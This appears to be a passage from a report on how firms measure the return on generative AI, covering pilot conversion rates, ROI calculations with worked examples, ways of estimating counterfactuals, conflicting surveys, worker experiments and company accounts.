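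Firms tend to be optimistic about unfinished pilots. Ammanath and Rowan (2026), who work for the consultancy Deloitte, report the results of its survey from August and September 2025. Only a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40 percent of their pilots into production, but 54 percent expected to do so.

### Whether a low conversion rate is bad

Since firms run pilots partly to weed out bad projects, a low conversion rate isn't bad in itself. *MIT's 95% AI failure rate is wrong*, a blog post from someone at Paid, a company that sells to AI businesses, likens counting unfinished pilots as failures to counting a programmer's two-week experiment as a failure. Vota (2025), in *Great News! MIT Says 95% Of All Corporate Generative AI Pilots Fail*, treats the high failure rate as a sign of AI's revolutionary potential, which is a stretch, since useless technologies also fail in trials. Still,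 a firm that spends $20,000 on each of ten pilots and finds one system that saves it $500,000 a year has done very well with a conversion rate of 10 percent. A conversion rate of 90 percent may mean that a firm is testing only things it already knew would work.

This defence holds only if the firm learns from the pilots it stops. If nobody measured how long the work took before a disappointing pilot, the firm can't tell whether the AI was slow or the staff had always been slow. If no one owns the pilot, nobody is responsible for fixing the data, following up with the lawyers or remembering why the pilot ended. Firms in this position can run the same failed trial twice. Gartner's low performers did not know the rate of return on 29 percent of their AI initiatives, so they had little basis for deciding which to stop.

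Gartner's high performers, by contrast, reported positive returns from 81 percent of their initiatives. Gartner defines them partly as firms that regularly review projects and move money away from weak ones or end them. Ending weak projects could raise the percentage without making any project better. Suppose a firm starts ten projects, five of which bring a return, and stops four of the others. If it counts only the projects still running, five out of six, or 83 percent, have a positive return. Stopping weak projects still saves money, but the 81 percent is poor evidence that high performers are better at choosing or running projects.

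There is some evidence that firms recover from failed attempts. In Pereira and colleagues' study, 61 percent of the successful projects followed at least one failed AI project. An early failure is therefore a bad reason to abandon a use of AI, though the study doesn't show that failure helps, because its sample could not include firms that failed once and never tried again.

One of these failures was a professional services company's first attempt to use AI in recruiting. Its project lead told the researchers that the attempt failed because the company had not accounted for bias and had expected AI to fix a process that needed redesigning. The failure is therefore little evidence of what a well-designed system would be worth. For its second attempt, the company mapped the recruiting process first and had the chief executive's support. The People Space's *What 51 real AI deployments reveal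 about where value actually comes from* reports that screening time fell from three hours per role to three minutes. A survey taken between the two attempts would have recorded only a failed pilot.

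## How a firm calculates the return on AI

When a recruiting team cuts the time it takes to screen candidates from three hours to three minutes, whether it saves money depends on what the recruiters do with the extra time. This problem affects most attempts to calculate a return on AI, and firms handle it so differently that their results are hard to compare.

### The formula and its inputs

For any stated period, the formula for ROI is:

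ROI = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost

A hypothetical company buys chatbot seats for 1,000 office workers at $30 a month each, or $360,000 a year. Setup costs another $250,000, of which $100,000 is for connecting the chatbot to the company's documents and reviewing its security. The other $150,000 is the cost of the workers' time for three hours of training each, at $50 an hour. The total first-year cost is $610,000.

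The company could easily leave out the cost of training its workers, because it receives no invoice for their time. Neely (2026), in *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*, reports that the consulting firm EY advises companies to include training, along with integration, cybersecurity, governance and changes to processes. If the company paid by the token, its costs would also rise with use, so its heaviest users would add to both the costs and the benefits. Most of the senior leaders in a survey by EY (2026) were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs.

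The benefit in this example is time saved. Suppose 400 of the workers each save two hours a week for 46 weeks, and the other 600 save nothing. The company saves 36,800 hours, worth $1.84 million at $50 an hour. A fuller calculation would add any extra revenue and the value of better work, and subtract the cost of new mistakes.

The two hours saved must exclude the time workers spend checking the chatbot's output. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts using AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the errors in and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes more, but somebody else now has to find the two errors, which may take far longer than that.

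Checking AI output can use up most of the time it appears to save. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, it described the best models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo contrasts this with the GDPval paper, which estimates the total time when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. It estimates that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, which saves 11 to 28 percent of the time. Newer models presumably fail less often, but somebody still has to read their output. Even if GPT-5 had never made a mistake, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

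### Turning saved time into money

Saved time produces a financial return only if the firm uses it to sell more, spend less or avoid hiring. The invented company's return therefore depends mostly on how many of the 36,800 hours it can use this way.

| Share of saved time that becomes money | Benefit | First-year ROI |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,840,000 | +202% |
| About 33% | $610,000 | 0% |
| A quarter | $460,000 | −25% |
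| None | $0 | −100% |

The saved hours add up to 20 full-time jobs, but they are spread across 400 people, so the company can't cut 20 jobs without reorganising the work. It would break even by avoiding about seven hires. A growing company could do this fairly easily by hiring 13 people next year instead of 20. A company that isn't growing would have to dismiss staff, spend less on freelancers and agencies, or find customers for the extra work.

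Some firms could lose money by saving time. If a lawyer who bills by the hour drafts a contract in six hours instead of eight, the client pays for six. The law firm gains only if it fills the other two hours with paid work or starts charging a fixed fee.

Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. Suh and Oh of the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week estimated that it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But the time they saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

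The survey's questions may partly explain this result. Workers reported how many fewer hours they now spend on each task, so someone who used the extra time to do more of the same task would report higher output and no time saved. The survey is good evidence that a firm shouldn't count reported time savings as output, but weaker evidence that firms gain nothing from AI.

Chief executives are more optimistic about how firms use the time saved. In the EY survey that Neely describes, 48 percent of 1,200 chief executives said their companies reinvest productivity gains in growth, innovation or transformation, while 23 percent said that complexity, regulation, risk or new work absorbs the gains. Reinvested time may eventually raise profit, but the firm can hardly count it as income in this year's calculation.

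ROI also depends on the period measured. If a quarter of the saved time becomes money every year, the invented company's ROI rises from −25 percent over one year to −5 percent over two and +4 percent over three, because the company pays for setup only once. Cancelling the 600 seats that save no time could raise ROI much more. In the second year, the company would then pay $144,000 for the same $460,000 of benefit, a return of 219 percent for that year.

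Many large firms seem prepared to wait longer than this. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that they are spending more on AI despite a payback period of five to six years. If a firm paid for a system upfront and gained the same amount from it each year, a five-year payback would mean an ROI of −80 percent after one year and +100 percent after ten. Hardly any AI system bought today will still be worth using in ten years, so a firm should probably not buy one if the purchase would take that long to justify.

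### Estimating what would have happened without AI

The two saved hours in the calculation so far are an assumption. To know that AI saved them, a firm needs to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, which researchers call the counterfactual.

A randomized rollout gives the most reliable estimate. The invented company could give seats to 500 workers chosen by lot now and to the other 500 in six months, and compare the two groups' work in the meantime. Because the choice is random, the groups should differ only in their access to AI, apart from luck. The comparison can still go wrong if people in the second group use free chatbots or get help from colleagues in the first. Drawing lots for whole teams would reduce such help. Someone who doesn't know which workers used AI should also check the quality of both groups' work.

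The next best method is a staggered rollout, in which departments get AI at different times and the firm compares those that have it with those still waiting. The reliability of the result depends on who chose the order, because if the keenest departments went first, they might have improved even without AI. The firm can check whether the departments' results were moving in parallel before the rollout. If it draws lots for the order, the method becomes a randomized rollout.

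A before-and-after comparison is easier but weaker, because other things change at the same time. If complaints fall after a company gives its support staff a chatbot, the reason may be that the company also fixed a faulty product. The method is adequate when the effect is huge and quick. Hardly anything except the new system could have cut the time needed to screen candidates from three hours to three minutes, though the comparison doesn't show whether the company still hires equally good people.

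Users' estimates are the least reliable and the cheapest to collect. Few people do the same task both with and without AI, so most have to guess how long the other way would have taken. They may forget the time they spent rewriting prompts or checking answers, and someone who likes the chatbot has a reason to overstate the time it saves if a low figure might lose them their access. Suh and Oh tried to reduce memory errors by asking about specific tasks instead of an overall total, and a firm could easily do the same.

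Even the best method may fail to prove a good return. In the invented company, 400 of the 1,000 workers each save two hours of a 40-hour week, an average saving of 2 percent across the whole workforce. Suppose every saved hour becomes output, and output typically varies by about 30 percent from one worker to another. With 500 people in each group, the comparison has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a 2 percent gain from no gain. Yet that gain is worth $1.84 million, a return of 202 percent. Comparing each worker with their own earlier output would narrow the margin, but a smaller company would have little chance of detecting the gain.

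Narrow systems are much easier to evaluate than chatbots. If an invoice system halves the time per invoice, a firm can see this within weeks from a few hundred invoices. A firm may therefore have good proof of its invoice system's value and none of its chatbot's, even if the chatbot is worth more. In such cases the chatbot's value is unproven because it is hard to measure, so the lack of proof is weak evidence about whether the firm should buy it.

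An experiment's result can also depend on how the data are averaged. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran a randomized study of experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025. Lijo reanalysed its 246 tasks and found that AI had slowed the programmers by 19 or 24 percent, depending on the type of average. Those tools are long out of date, but a firm can face the same problem with its own data. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 12 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The average of the two percentage changes is zero, but the total time falls by 16 percent. A manager who pays for the hours should care about the total, which Lijo also recommends measuring.

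If each task in a study is done only once, the study also can't show which tasks AI helped with. In METR's data, the share of tasks AI helped with could be anywhere from 3 to 82 percent. A firm can use the average effect to decide whether to keep a system, but to decide where to use it, the firm needs separate comparisons for different kinds of work.

### Quality and shared benefits

A firm can calculate the value of better quality when it knows how much its mistakes cost. If an AI system cuts errors from 3 to 1 percent of 100,000 invoices a year, and each error costs $20 to correct, the firm saves $40,000 a year. There is no such formula for a clearer report to the board, which may be worth more than that or nothing.

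When AI saves time but lets more errors through, Lijo suggests calculating how much an error would have to cost to cancel the benefit. The firm divides the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and causes three extra errors per hundred tasks, the firm benefits as long as an error costs it less than 600 minutes (ten hours) of work. A manager who doesn't know exactly what an error costs can often still judge whether it costs more or less than that.

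A firm that measures only time may reward carelessness. Lijo gave an AI reviewer a series of AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to check. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when he told it the true error rate. The experiment involved no people, but an employee who trusts a chatbot too much could easily make the same mistake, and would look more productive because they spent less time checking.

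Other benefits are shared by several projects. Suppose a company spends $250,000 on cleaning up its customer records, which four AI projects then use. Each project costs another $100,000 and brings in $200,000. If the first project is charged the full cost of the cleanup, its ROI is −43 percent, and the company may stop there. The four projects together have an ROI of 23 percent. It therefore makes sense to judge them as a group, but the company should name the later projects in advance. Otherwise, a manager can justify any loss by claiming that later projects will benefit.

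Returns can also look too high when more than one project counts the same benefit. If sales and marketing each use AI to win the same $50,000 customer, both may claim the whole $50,000, and the projects' reported returns will add up to more than the company earned.

In surveys of technology companies by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, 61 percent of executives believed that AI was creating more value than they could accurately quantify, and 33 percent believed this of AI agents. The executives could well be right, because ordinary differences between workers can easily hide a 2 percent gain. But people who had spent a lot on AI and gained little might say the same. EY also found that the companies lacked clear measures of AI's effect across the business, so the executives had little evidence for their belief.

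### How firms measure in practice

Most large American firms say they measure the return on generative AI. For *Accountable Acceleration*, Korst, Puntoni and Tambe (2025) surveyed about 800 managers and executives at companies with more than 1,000 employees, on behalf of the Wharton business school and the research firm GBK Collective, and 72 percent reported formal measurement. But among organisations that measured anything, the most common method, at 47 percent, was assessing employees' engagement or productivity, with clicks and hours of use as examples. Counting clicks shows how much employees use AI, but doesn't measure the return. A third compared their use of AI with that of similar companies, which is even further from measuring a return.

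Forty-six percent of the organisations that measured anything, or about 43 percent of the whole sample, tracked profits or losses specific to generative AI. Yet 74 percent of respondents reported a positive return, so at least 31 percent of all respondents must have done so without knowing of any such figures. They could still be right, since the survey asked for an answer "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", and the most positive option could mean major operational improvements as well as financial returns.

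In the latest survey in the series, Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), 80 percent of leaders report a positive return, but only 28 percent call it strongly positive. In 2025, 35 percent called their return significantly positive. If respondents take "strongly" and "significantly" to mean the same thing, more firms now see some return but fewer see a large one.

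Of the departments that measured AI by its effect on growth, 35 percent reported a strong return, compared with 13 percent of those that measured only efficiency. Changing the measure wouldn't necessarily improve the return, because a department whose AI has already brought in new customers is more likely to measure growth. Still, the difference fits the problem that saved hours, unlike new sales, are not yet money.

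Firms spend the most on productivity gains, even though these are the hardest benefit of AI to find in their accounts. Gartner found that 75 percent of functional leaders wanted such gains, and that this goal accounted for about 30 percent of functions' AI spending, nearly twice as much as any other.

Keeping track of returns also affects how successful a firm appears. Gartner's low performers didn't know the return on some of their AI initiatives, and some of those may be profitable. Part of the gap between them and the high performers, which constantly track ROI, could therefore be due to poorer records rather than worse projects. Even among chief executives, only 16 percent in the survey Neely describes had both detailed, real-time information on AI costs and high confidence in the return, though another 56 percent had reliable information on most costs and reasonable confidence.

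### Why surveys disagree about returns

Other surveys seem to contradict Wharton's, though the surveys asked different questions, as the table shows. McEachran (2026), in *How to benchmark AI budgets to optimize ROI*, cites a survey of more than 4,400 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56 percent had yet to see a financial benefit from AI and only 12 percent had seen both higher revenue and lower costs. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reports that hardly any organisations say they have met their productivity and savings goals.

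| What respondents reported | Percent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Their organisation has a positive return on AI | 80 | Wharton and GBK Collective |
| AI has raised their own productivity | 80 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| AI has contributed at least something to EBIT | 37 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Their company has yet to see a financial benefit | 56 | McEachran |
| Their organisation has met its productivity and savings goals | 3 | Moore |

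Managers at the invented company could honestly give conflicting answers about the return on AI. Suppose the company turns a quarter of the time it saves into money, so it gets back $460,000 of the $610,000 it spent. A department head whose staff finish their reports earlier tells Wharton that the return is positive, and tells McKinsey that AI has made her more productive. The finance director knows the company got back less than it spent, so he says that AI has added nothing to EBIT. The chief executive tells PwC that she hasn't seen a financial benefit yet. If the board approved the purchase because it expected a 100 percent return, the company has also missed its goal.

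Survey answers also vary with seniority. In the 2025 Wharton survey, 45 percent of vice presidents and more senior executives reported a significantly positive return, compared with 27 percent of managers and directors, who were twice as likely to say it was too early to tell. The executives may see benefits across the company that a manager can't, or they may be further from the problems and keener to defend their own decision. The 2026 survey was the first in the series to compare leaders with entry- and mid-level employees, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). Seventy-three percent of the leaders said workflows had changed significantly, compared with 58 percent of the employees.

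The survey results agree much more closely on questions about financial gains. Thirty-seven percent of McKinsey's respondents attribute some EBIT to AI, and at most 44 percent of the chief executives PwC surveyed have seen a financial benefit. The samples differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but both results suggest that fewer than half of firms can see a gain from AI in their accounts.

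In EY's surveys of technology executives, 43 percent reported returns above 50 percent on AI assistants and only about 16 percent reported none. Yet according to The Information's *Businesses Still Don't See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says*, EY says businesses still aren't seeing substantial revenue gains or cost reductions, although an EY executive's clients don't want to slow their spending. The difference may arise because technology companies do better than EY's other clients. But a firm can also report a 50 percent return without any change in its revenue or costs if it calculates the return by multiplying saved hours by wages. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking firms what share of the saved time they have sold to customers or cut from a budget.

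## Whether the gains reach revenue and profit

Generative AI speeds up some kinds of work, but little of the gain has so far reached the revenue or profit of the firms that use it. Some of it is lost in later stages of the work, and employees take some as free time. The rest is usually too small to detect in a company's accounts.

### Experiments with workers

The best-known studies tested tools that suggest a reply or a few lines of code and leave the rest to a person. One such tool raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14 to 15 percent on average, and by 34 percent among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Programmers building a simple web server worked about 56 percent faster with an AI assistant. The gain was smaller in real jobs, where three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that those with access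 to an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the effect also varied by employer. GitHub's Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft but by only about 8 percent at Accenture.

Office assistants also save time, but the benefit to firms is less clear. In an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, Microsoft gave a random group access to its 365 Copilot assistant. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that people with access spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a 12 percent drop, and that those who used the assistant also worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people did.

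In a newer study, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined an AI agent that chats with customers of Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, and tries to solve their problems by itself. Alibaba, which employs one of the researchers, ran the experiment in August 2024, so the model behind the agent is old. The company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise the agent on standard queries while handling other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

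The AI agent shortened the average chat by only 3.2 percent, partly because 5.8 percent of chats were simple enough for it. Those chats became 17 percent shorter. Customers rated them 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale but were no more likely to come back with the same problem. When the agent finished a chat alone, which it did in only 35 percent of its chats, it took about 65 percent less time than a person did on a similar one. When it handed over a customer who was already annoyed, the chat took 41 percent longer than one a person handled from the start.

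Workers with the agent also became 1.8 percent faster at the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they switched between customers less. These chats made up 94 percent of the total, so they probably account for more of the time saved than the agent's chats do. A firm that evaluated only the agent's chats would have missed this saving.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that Alibaba made money from the agent. The company pays these workers by the chat, including chats the agent handles, so shorter chats don't automatically reduce its wage bill. Good workers may also gain less than others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on an Alibaba experiment with an assistant rather than an agent. Staff replied faster, but the tool may have disrupted the work of the best ones.

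### From code to finished products

Current agents have much larger effects on programming than the early assistants did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company nearly reached it after ten months.

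In a study of one company by He and colleagues, developers submitted about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50 percent as they used it more. The study compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. The developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

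With more code to check, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, software took over much of the reviewing, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo more changes than before, so the code was probably not much worse. But the study counts pull requests, which don't bring in revenue by themselves.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measure the gain closer to the customer in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

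| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times as many |

The main reason is probably that people still do much of the later work. Suppose a team needs ten hours to write a feature and another ten to review, test and release it. If AI writes the code instantly, the team still needs ten hours per feature, so it can at most double its output. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean they can't replace each other at all, so a team can do little to make up for a shortage of reviewers by writing more code.

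More releases don't necessarily bring more users, either. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet. These figures don't include software that firms build for themselves. A 30 percent rise in releases of that software could be worth a lot, because the firm doesn't have to find customers for it.

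### What executives report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives said AI had not changed their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, increase output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent.

The CFO Survey allows a closer look at these claims because it measures productivity in two ways. The finance executives estimated how much AI had raised output per worker, and they separately estimated its effects on revenue and on employment. Baslandze and colleagues used the second set of answers to calculate an implied figure:

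Implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For example, if AI raises a firm's revenue by 1 percent and lets it employ 0.5 percent fewer people, the implied productivity growth is 1.5 percent. The executives reported average productivity growth from AI of 1.8 percent for 2025, but their answers on revenue and employment implied only 0.6 percent. For 2026 they expected 3.0 percent, but their revenue and employment forecasts implied 1.8 percent.

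Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects better quality that customers have not yet paid for and extra output that the firm has not yet sold. They point out that the growth reported for 2025 is about the same as the growth implied for 2026, as expected if revenue lags by a year. But the people who reported the 2025 growth also made the 2026 forecast, so the match shows only that they are consistently optimistic.

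Revenue can also understate a real gain if the firm cuts its prices. A translation agency that handles 10 percent more documents and charges 10 percent less for each has raised its output per worker, but its revenue has fallen slightly.

Rounding may also explain some of the gap. The executives chose from ranges, and Baslandze and colleagues counted "1 to 5%" as 3 percent and "little to no change" as zero. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.9 percent and cut its employment by 0.6 percent, its productivity would rise by 1.5 percent, but the executive's answers would be counted as reported growth of 3 percent and implied growth of zero. They found a similar gap when they used the ends of each range instead of the middle, but this may not rule out rounding as a cause if small changes still counted as zero.

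The average gain also comes from a minority of firms. In the CFO Survey, implied growth in 2025 was zero or negative for at least three quarters of firms. Similarly, nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they had seen no effect. Many of the CFO Survey firms without growth had spent nothing on AI. Firms that had spent money on it had average implied growth of 0.8 to 1.5 percent, depending on the sector.

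The two surveys agree much less about the future. One points to a gain of 1.4 percent over three years, or less than half a percent a year, while the finance executives' answers in the other imply 1.8 percent in 2026 alone. There is some reason to trust the lower figure more. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. The finance executives have forecast their firms' sales and wages well, but they have had far more practice with those than with the effects of AI.

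### Who reports a profit

McKinsey's survey shows a similar gap. 80 percent of respondents say AI has made them more productive, but 37 percent say it has added to EBIT. The EBIT figure has hardly changed in a year, although more organisations are now scaling AI.

Many respondents see savings in a department even if they see no effect on total profit. About four in ten of those whose organisations use AI in supply chain management say it has lowered costs there, mostly by 10 percent or less. Such savings are hard to notice in a company's total costs. If a company has total costs of $100 million and spends $4 million of that on supply chain staff and systems, a 5 percent saving there is $200,000, or 0.2 percent of the total.

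McKinsey calls the 6 percent of respondents who report a large gain in EBIT "high performers". Nearly three quarters of them say their organisations have fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Most of their organisations use AI to pursue growth or innovation as well as efficiency. These organisations are about twice as likely as others to have senior leaders who are committed to AI and a defined process for measuring its effects, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI.

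The survey can't show that these habits cause higher profits, though McKinsey presents them as a model for other organisations. A company that has already made money from AI can more easily afford to redesign its work and spend more on AI. Well-managed companies may also be more likely both to have these habits and to profit from AI. And the same person judges the company's habits and its profit from AI, so an enthusiast may answer favourably about both.

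Redesigning workflows isn't enough by itself. About 68 of the 92 high performers and about 357 of the 1,429 other respondents work in organisations that have redesigned workflows, so only about one in six respondents from these organisations reports a large gain. That is still far more than the roughly 2 percent among organisations that did not, and the practice may well help. But a company that spends heavily on redesign because Tinkoff and colleagues recommend it should expect worse odds of a large gain than the comparison with high performers suggests.

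### What company accounts show

Few large American companies have put a figure on what AI adds to their earnings. Goldman Sachs analysed S&P 500 companies' earnings calls for the second quarter of 2026 and found that 11 percent of the companies gave a figure for AI's effect on a particular task, such as coding or customer support, but only 2 percent, about ten companies, gave one for its effect on earnings. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*, an Investing.com article on the analysis, reports that earnings grew at about the same rate whether or not companies had quantified productivity gains.

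These shares have hardly changed since the fourth quarter of 2025, when 10 percent of companies gave a figure for a particular use. Two companies, S&P Global and the cleaning products maker Ecolab, gave a figure for earnings for the first time that quarter, according to Sherwood News. Executives usually like to tell investors about higher profits, so the silence of the others is some evidence that most of them have little to report, though a company may keep quiet about a gain so that its customers don't ask for lower prices.

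When executives link AI to productivity, they mostly talk about future gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify statements from about 490,000 earnings calls between 2000 and 2025. About 95 percent of the statements that linked productivity to AI concerned future gains, compared with about three quarters of other statements about productivity.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. His evidence, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, is that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500.

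Margins could stay flat even if AI were paying off. Wages, interest rates and energy prices also affect margins, which might have fallen without AI. Margins would also stay flat if all the companies in an industry became more efficient and cut their prices. But Slok's figures make a large, widespread rise in profit very unlikely. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, still expects AI investment to pay off eventually in higher productivity and profits, partly through disruption in the labour market.

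A better test compares companies that use AI with similar ones that do not. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, analysed the accounts of 13,331 listed companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described its own use of AI on earnings calls in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, growth and margins.

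Before ChatGPT came out, adopters' revenue grew 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than their matches', and their revenue per employee grew 1.4 points more slowly. Since late 2022, adopters' revenue per employee has grown 1.6 points faster than their matches'. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifteen, so the result is encouraging but far from certain. About half of the difference comes from slower hiring rather than faster sales. Adopters' profit margins also rose by about two points relative to their matches', but the two groups' margins were already diverging before adoption, so this result is unreliable.

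Rice and Guerrini's definition of adoption also includes companies that put AI into the products they sell, and these may be earning money from demand for AI rather than from working more efficiently. Some companies may have mentioned AI when making staff cuts they had already planned. Still, Rice and Guerrini's findings are some of the best evidence that AI has begun to affect the financial results of companies that use it rather than sell it, and the effect looks modest.

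### Why profits have hardly moved

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Research on the period found that spending on computers paid off only when firms also reorganised their work, trained people and let more employees make decisions. This history suggests that AI's gains may only be delayed.

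Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's productivity J-curve describes how such a delay works. When a firm adopts a major new technology, its accounts show most of the training and reorganisation as a cost, even though it is an investment. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild its order system around AI. Its revenue per employee falls by about 5 percent. If the new system then lets everyone handle 8 percent more orders, revenue per employee rises above its old level, completing the J shape on a graph.

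If this explains the missing profits, firms should look worse soon after adoption and better later, and those that reorganise should gain most. Consistent with this, the adopters in Rice and Guerrini's data did worse before they did better, and the developers studied by He and colleagues gained more the longer they used AI.

Neither finding is conclusive. Rice and Guerrini split their results into before and after ChatGPT rather than by how long each company had used AI, so better technology could explain the improvement just as well as longer use. The models at the software company also improved while the developers were learning to use them.

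The strongest evidence for reorganising work around AI comes from an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, described in *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. Researchers told some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised. These start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control group, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top 10 percent of firms, so a typical start-up probably gained much less. A bank may also need years to make changes that a start-up can make in a week. But the result suggests that some firms gain little from AI because they don't know where to use it, and that information can help.

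Some of the gain may go to customers. If several accountancy firms use AI to prepare tax returns faster, competition may force them all to lower their fees, and none will earn more. National productivity should still rise, because the statistics adjust for prices. There is little sign of this yet in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. After adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, this measure rose by only 0.07 percent in the United States in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed. The measure is volatile, so AI could have raised it by half a percent while something else pulled it down. But if customers were already receiving large gains, it would probably have risen more.

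There is better evidence that workers keep part of the gain. Korean workers who used AI saved time without producing noticeably more, though Suh and Oh found that about half of the users saved hardly any time. Across the whole workforce, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent of working hours. The office workers with Copilot also spent less time on email without clearly doing more tasks. Rice and Guerrini cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) on Danish workers as another sign that AI use is high but has had little effect on outcomes such as employment and hours. Workers may give their employers more of the time they save as managers learn how fast the work can now be done.

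The gain that reaches firms is probably too small for most of them to detect. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue, a $40 million wage bill and $10 million in profit. If AI saves 1.4 percent of working time, as in Korea, the saved time is worth $560,000. If the company turns a quarter of that into money, it gains $140,000 before paying for the AI, or 1.4 percent of its profit. Profit can change by 10 percent from year to year for other reasons, so nobody could find the effect of AI by looking at total profit.

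Goldman's strategists expected a similarly small gain for large companies. In December 2025 they forecast that S&P 500 earnings per share would rise by 12 percent in 2026, and that AI-driven productivity would contribute about 0.4 percent that year and 1.5 percent in 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman's Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025). If they are right, a firm that waits for proof in its competitors' profits will wait a long time, even if AI would be worth buying now.

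Many firms may also profit little from AI because they have gained nothing from it. This can't be the general explanation, because AI clearly helped support staff and programmers do more in the experiments. But most of the firms in the CFO Survey report no gain in revenue per worker, and some of them have little work that AI can do well. Others may save time in one place and lose it in another, as when programmers write code faster than reviewers can check it.

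The evidence therefore best supports the view that the gains are small and that bottlenecks and workers absorb part of them. Delay probably matters too, especially at firms that have begun to reorganise, but it is harder to prove because it mostly concerns profits that don't exist yet. The CFO Survey could soon test whether delay explains the gap. If AI's benefits for revenue are only a year late, the executives' answers for 2026 should imply productivity growth of about 1.8 percent. If the figure stays near 0.6 percent while they continue to report much larger gains, delay will be a less convincing explanation.

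## Fear of missing out as a reason to buy

Most firms can't find a gain from AI in their accounts, yet most large ones plan to spend more on it. Fear of missing out could explain this, but people use the phrase for at least four motives, some of which are good reasons to buy. A firm may expect to lose customers to a rival that adopts first. It may take its rivals' purchases as a sign that AI works. A manager may not want to be the only one to blame if the decision turns out badly. Or the firm may want its investors and board to see it using AI.

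### A rival's head start

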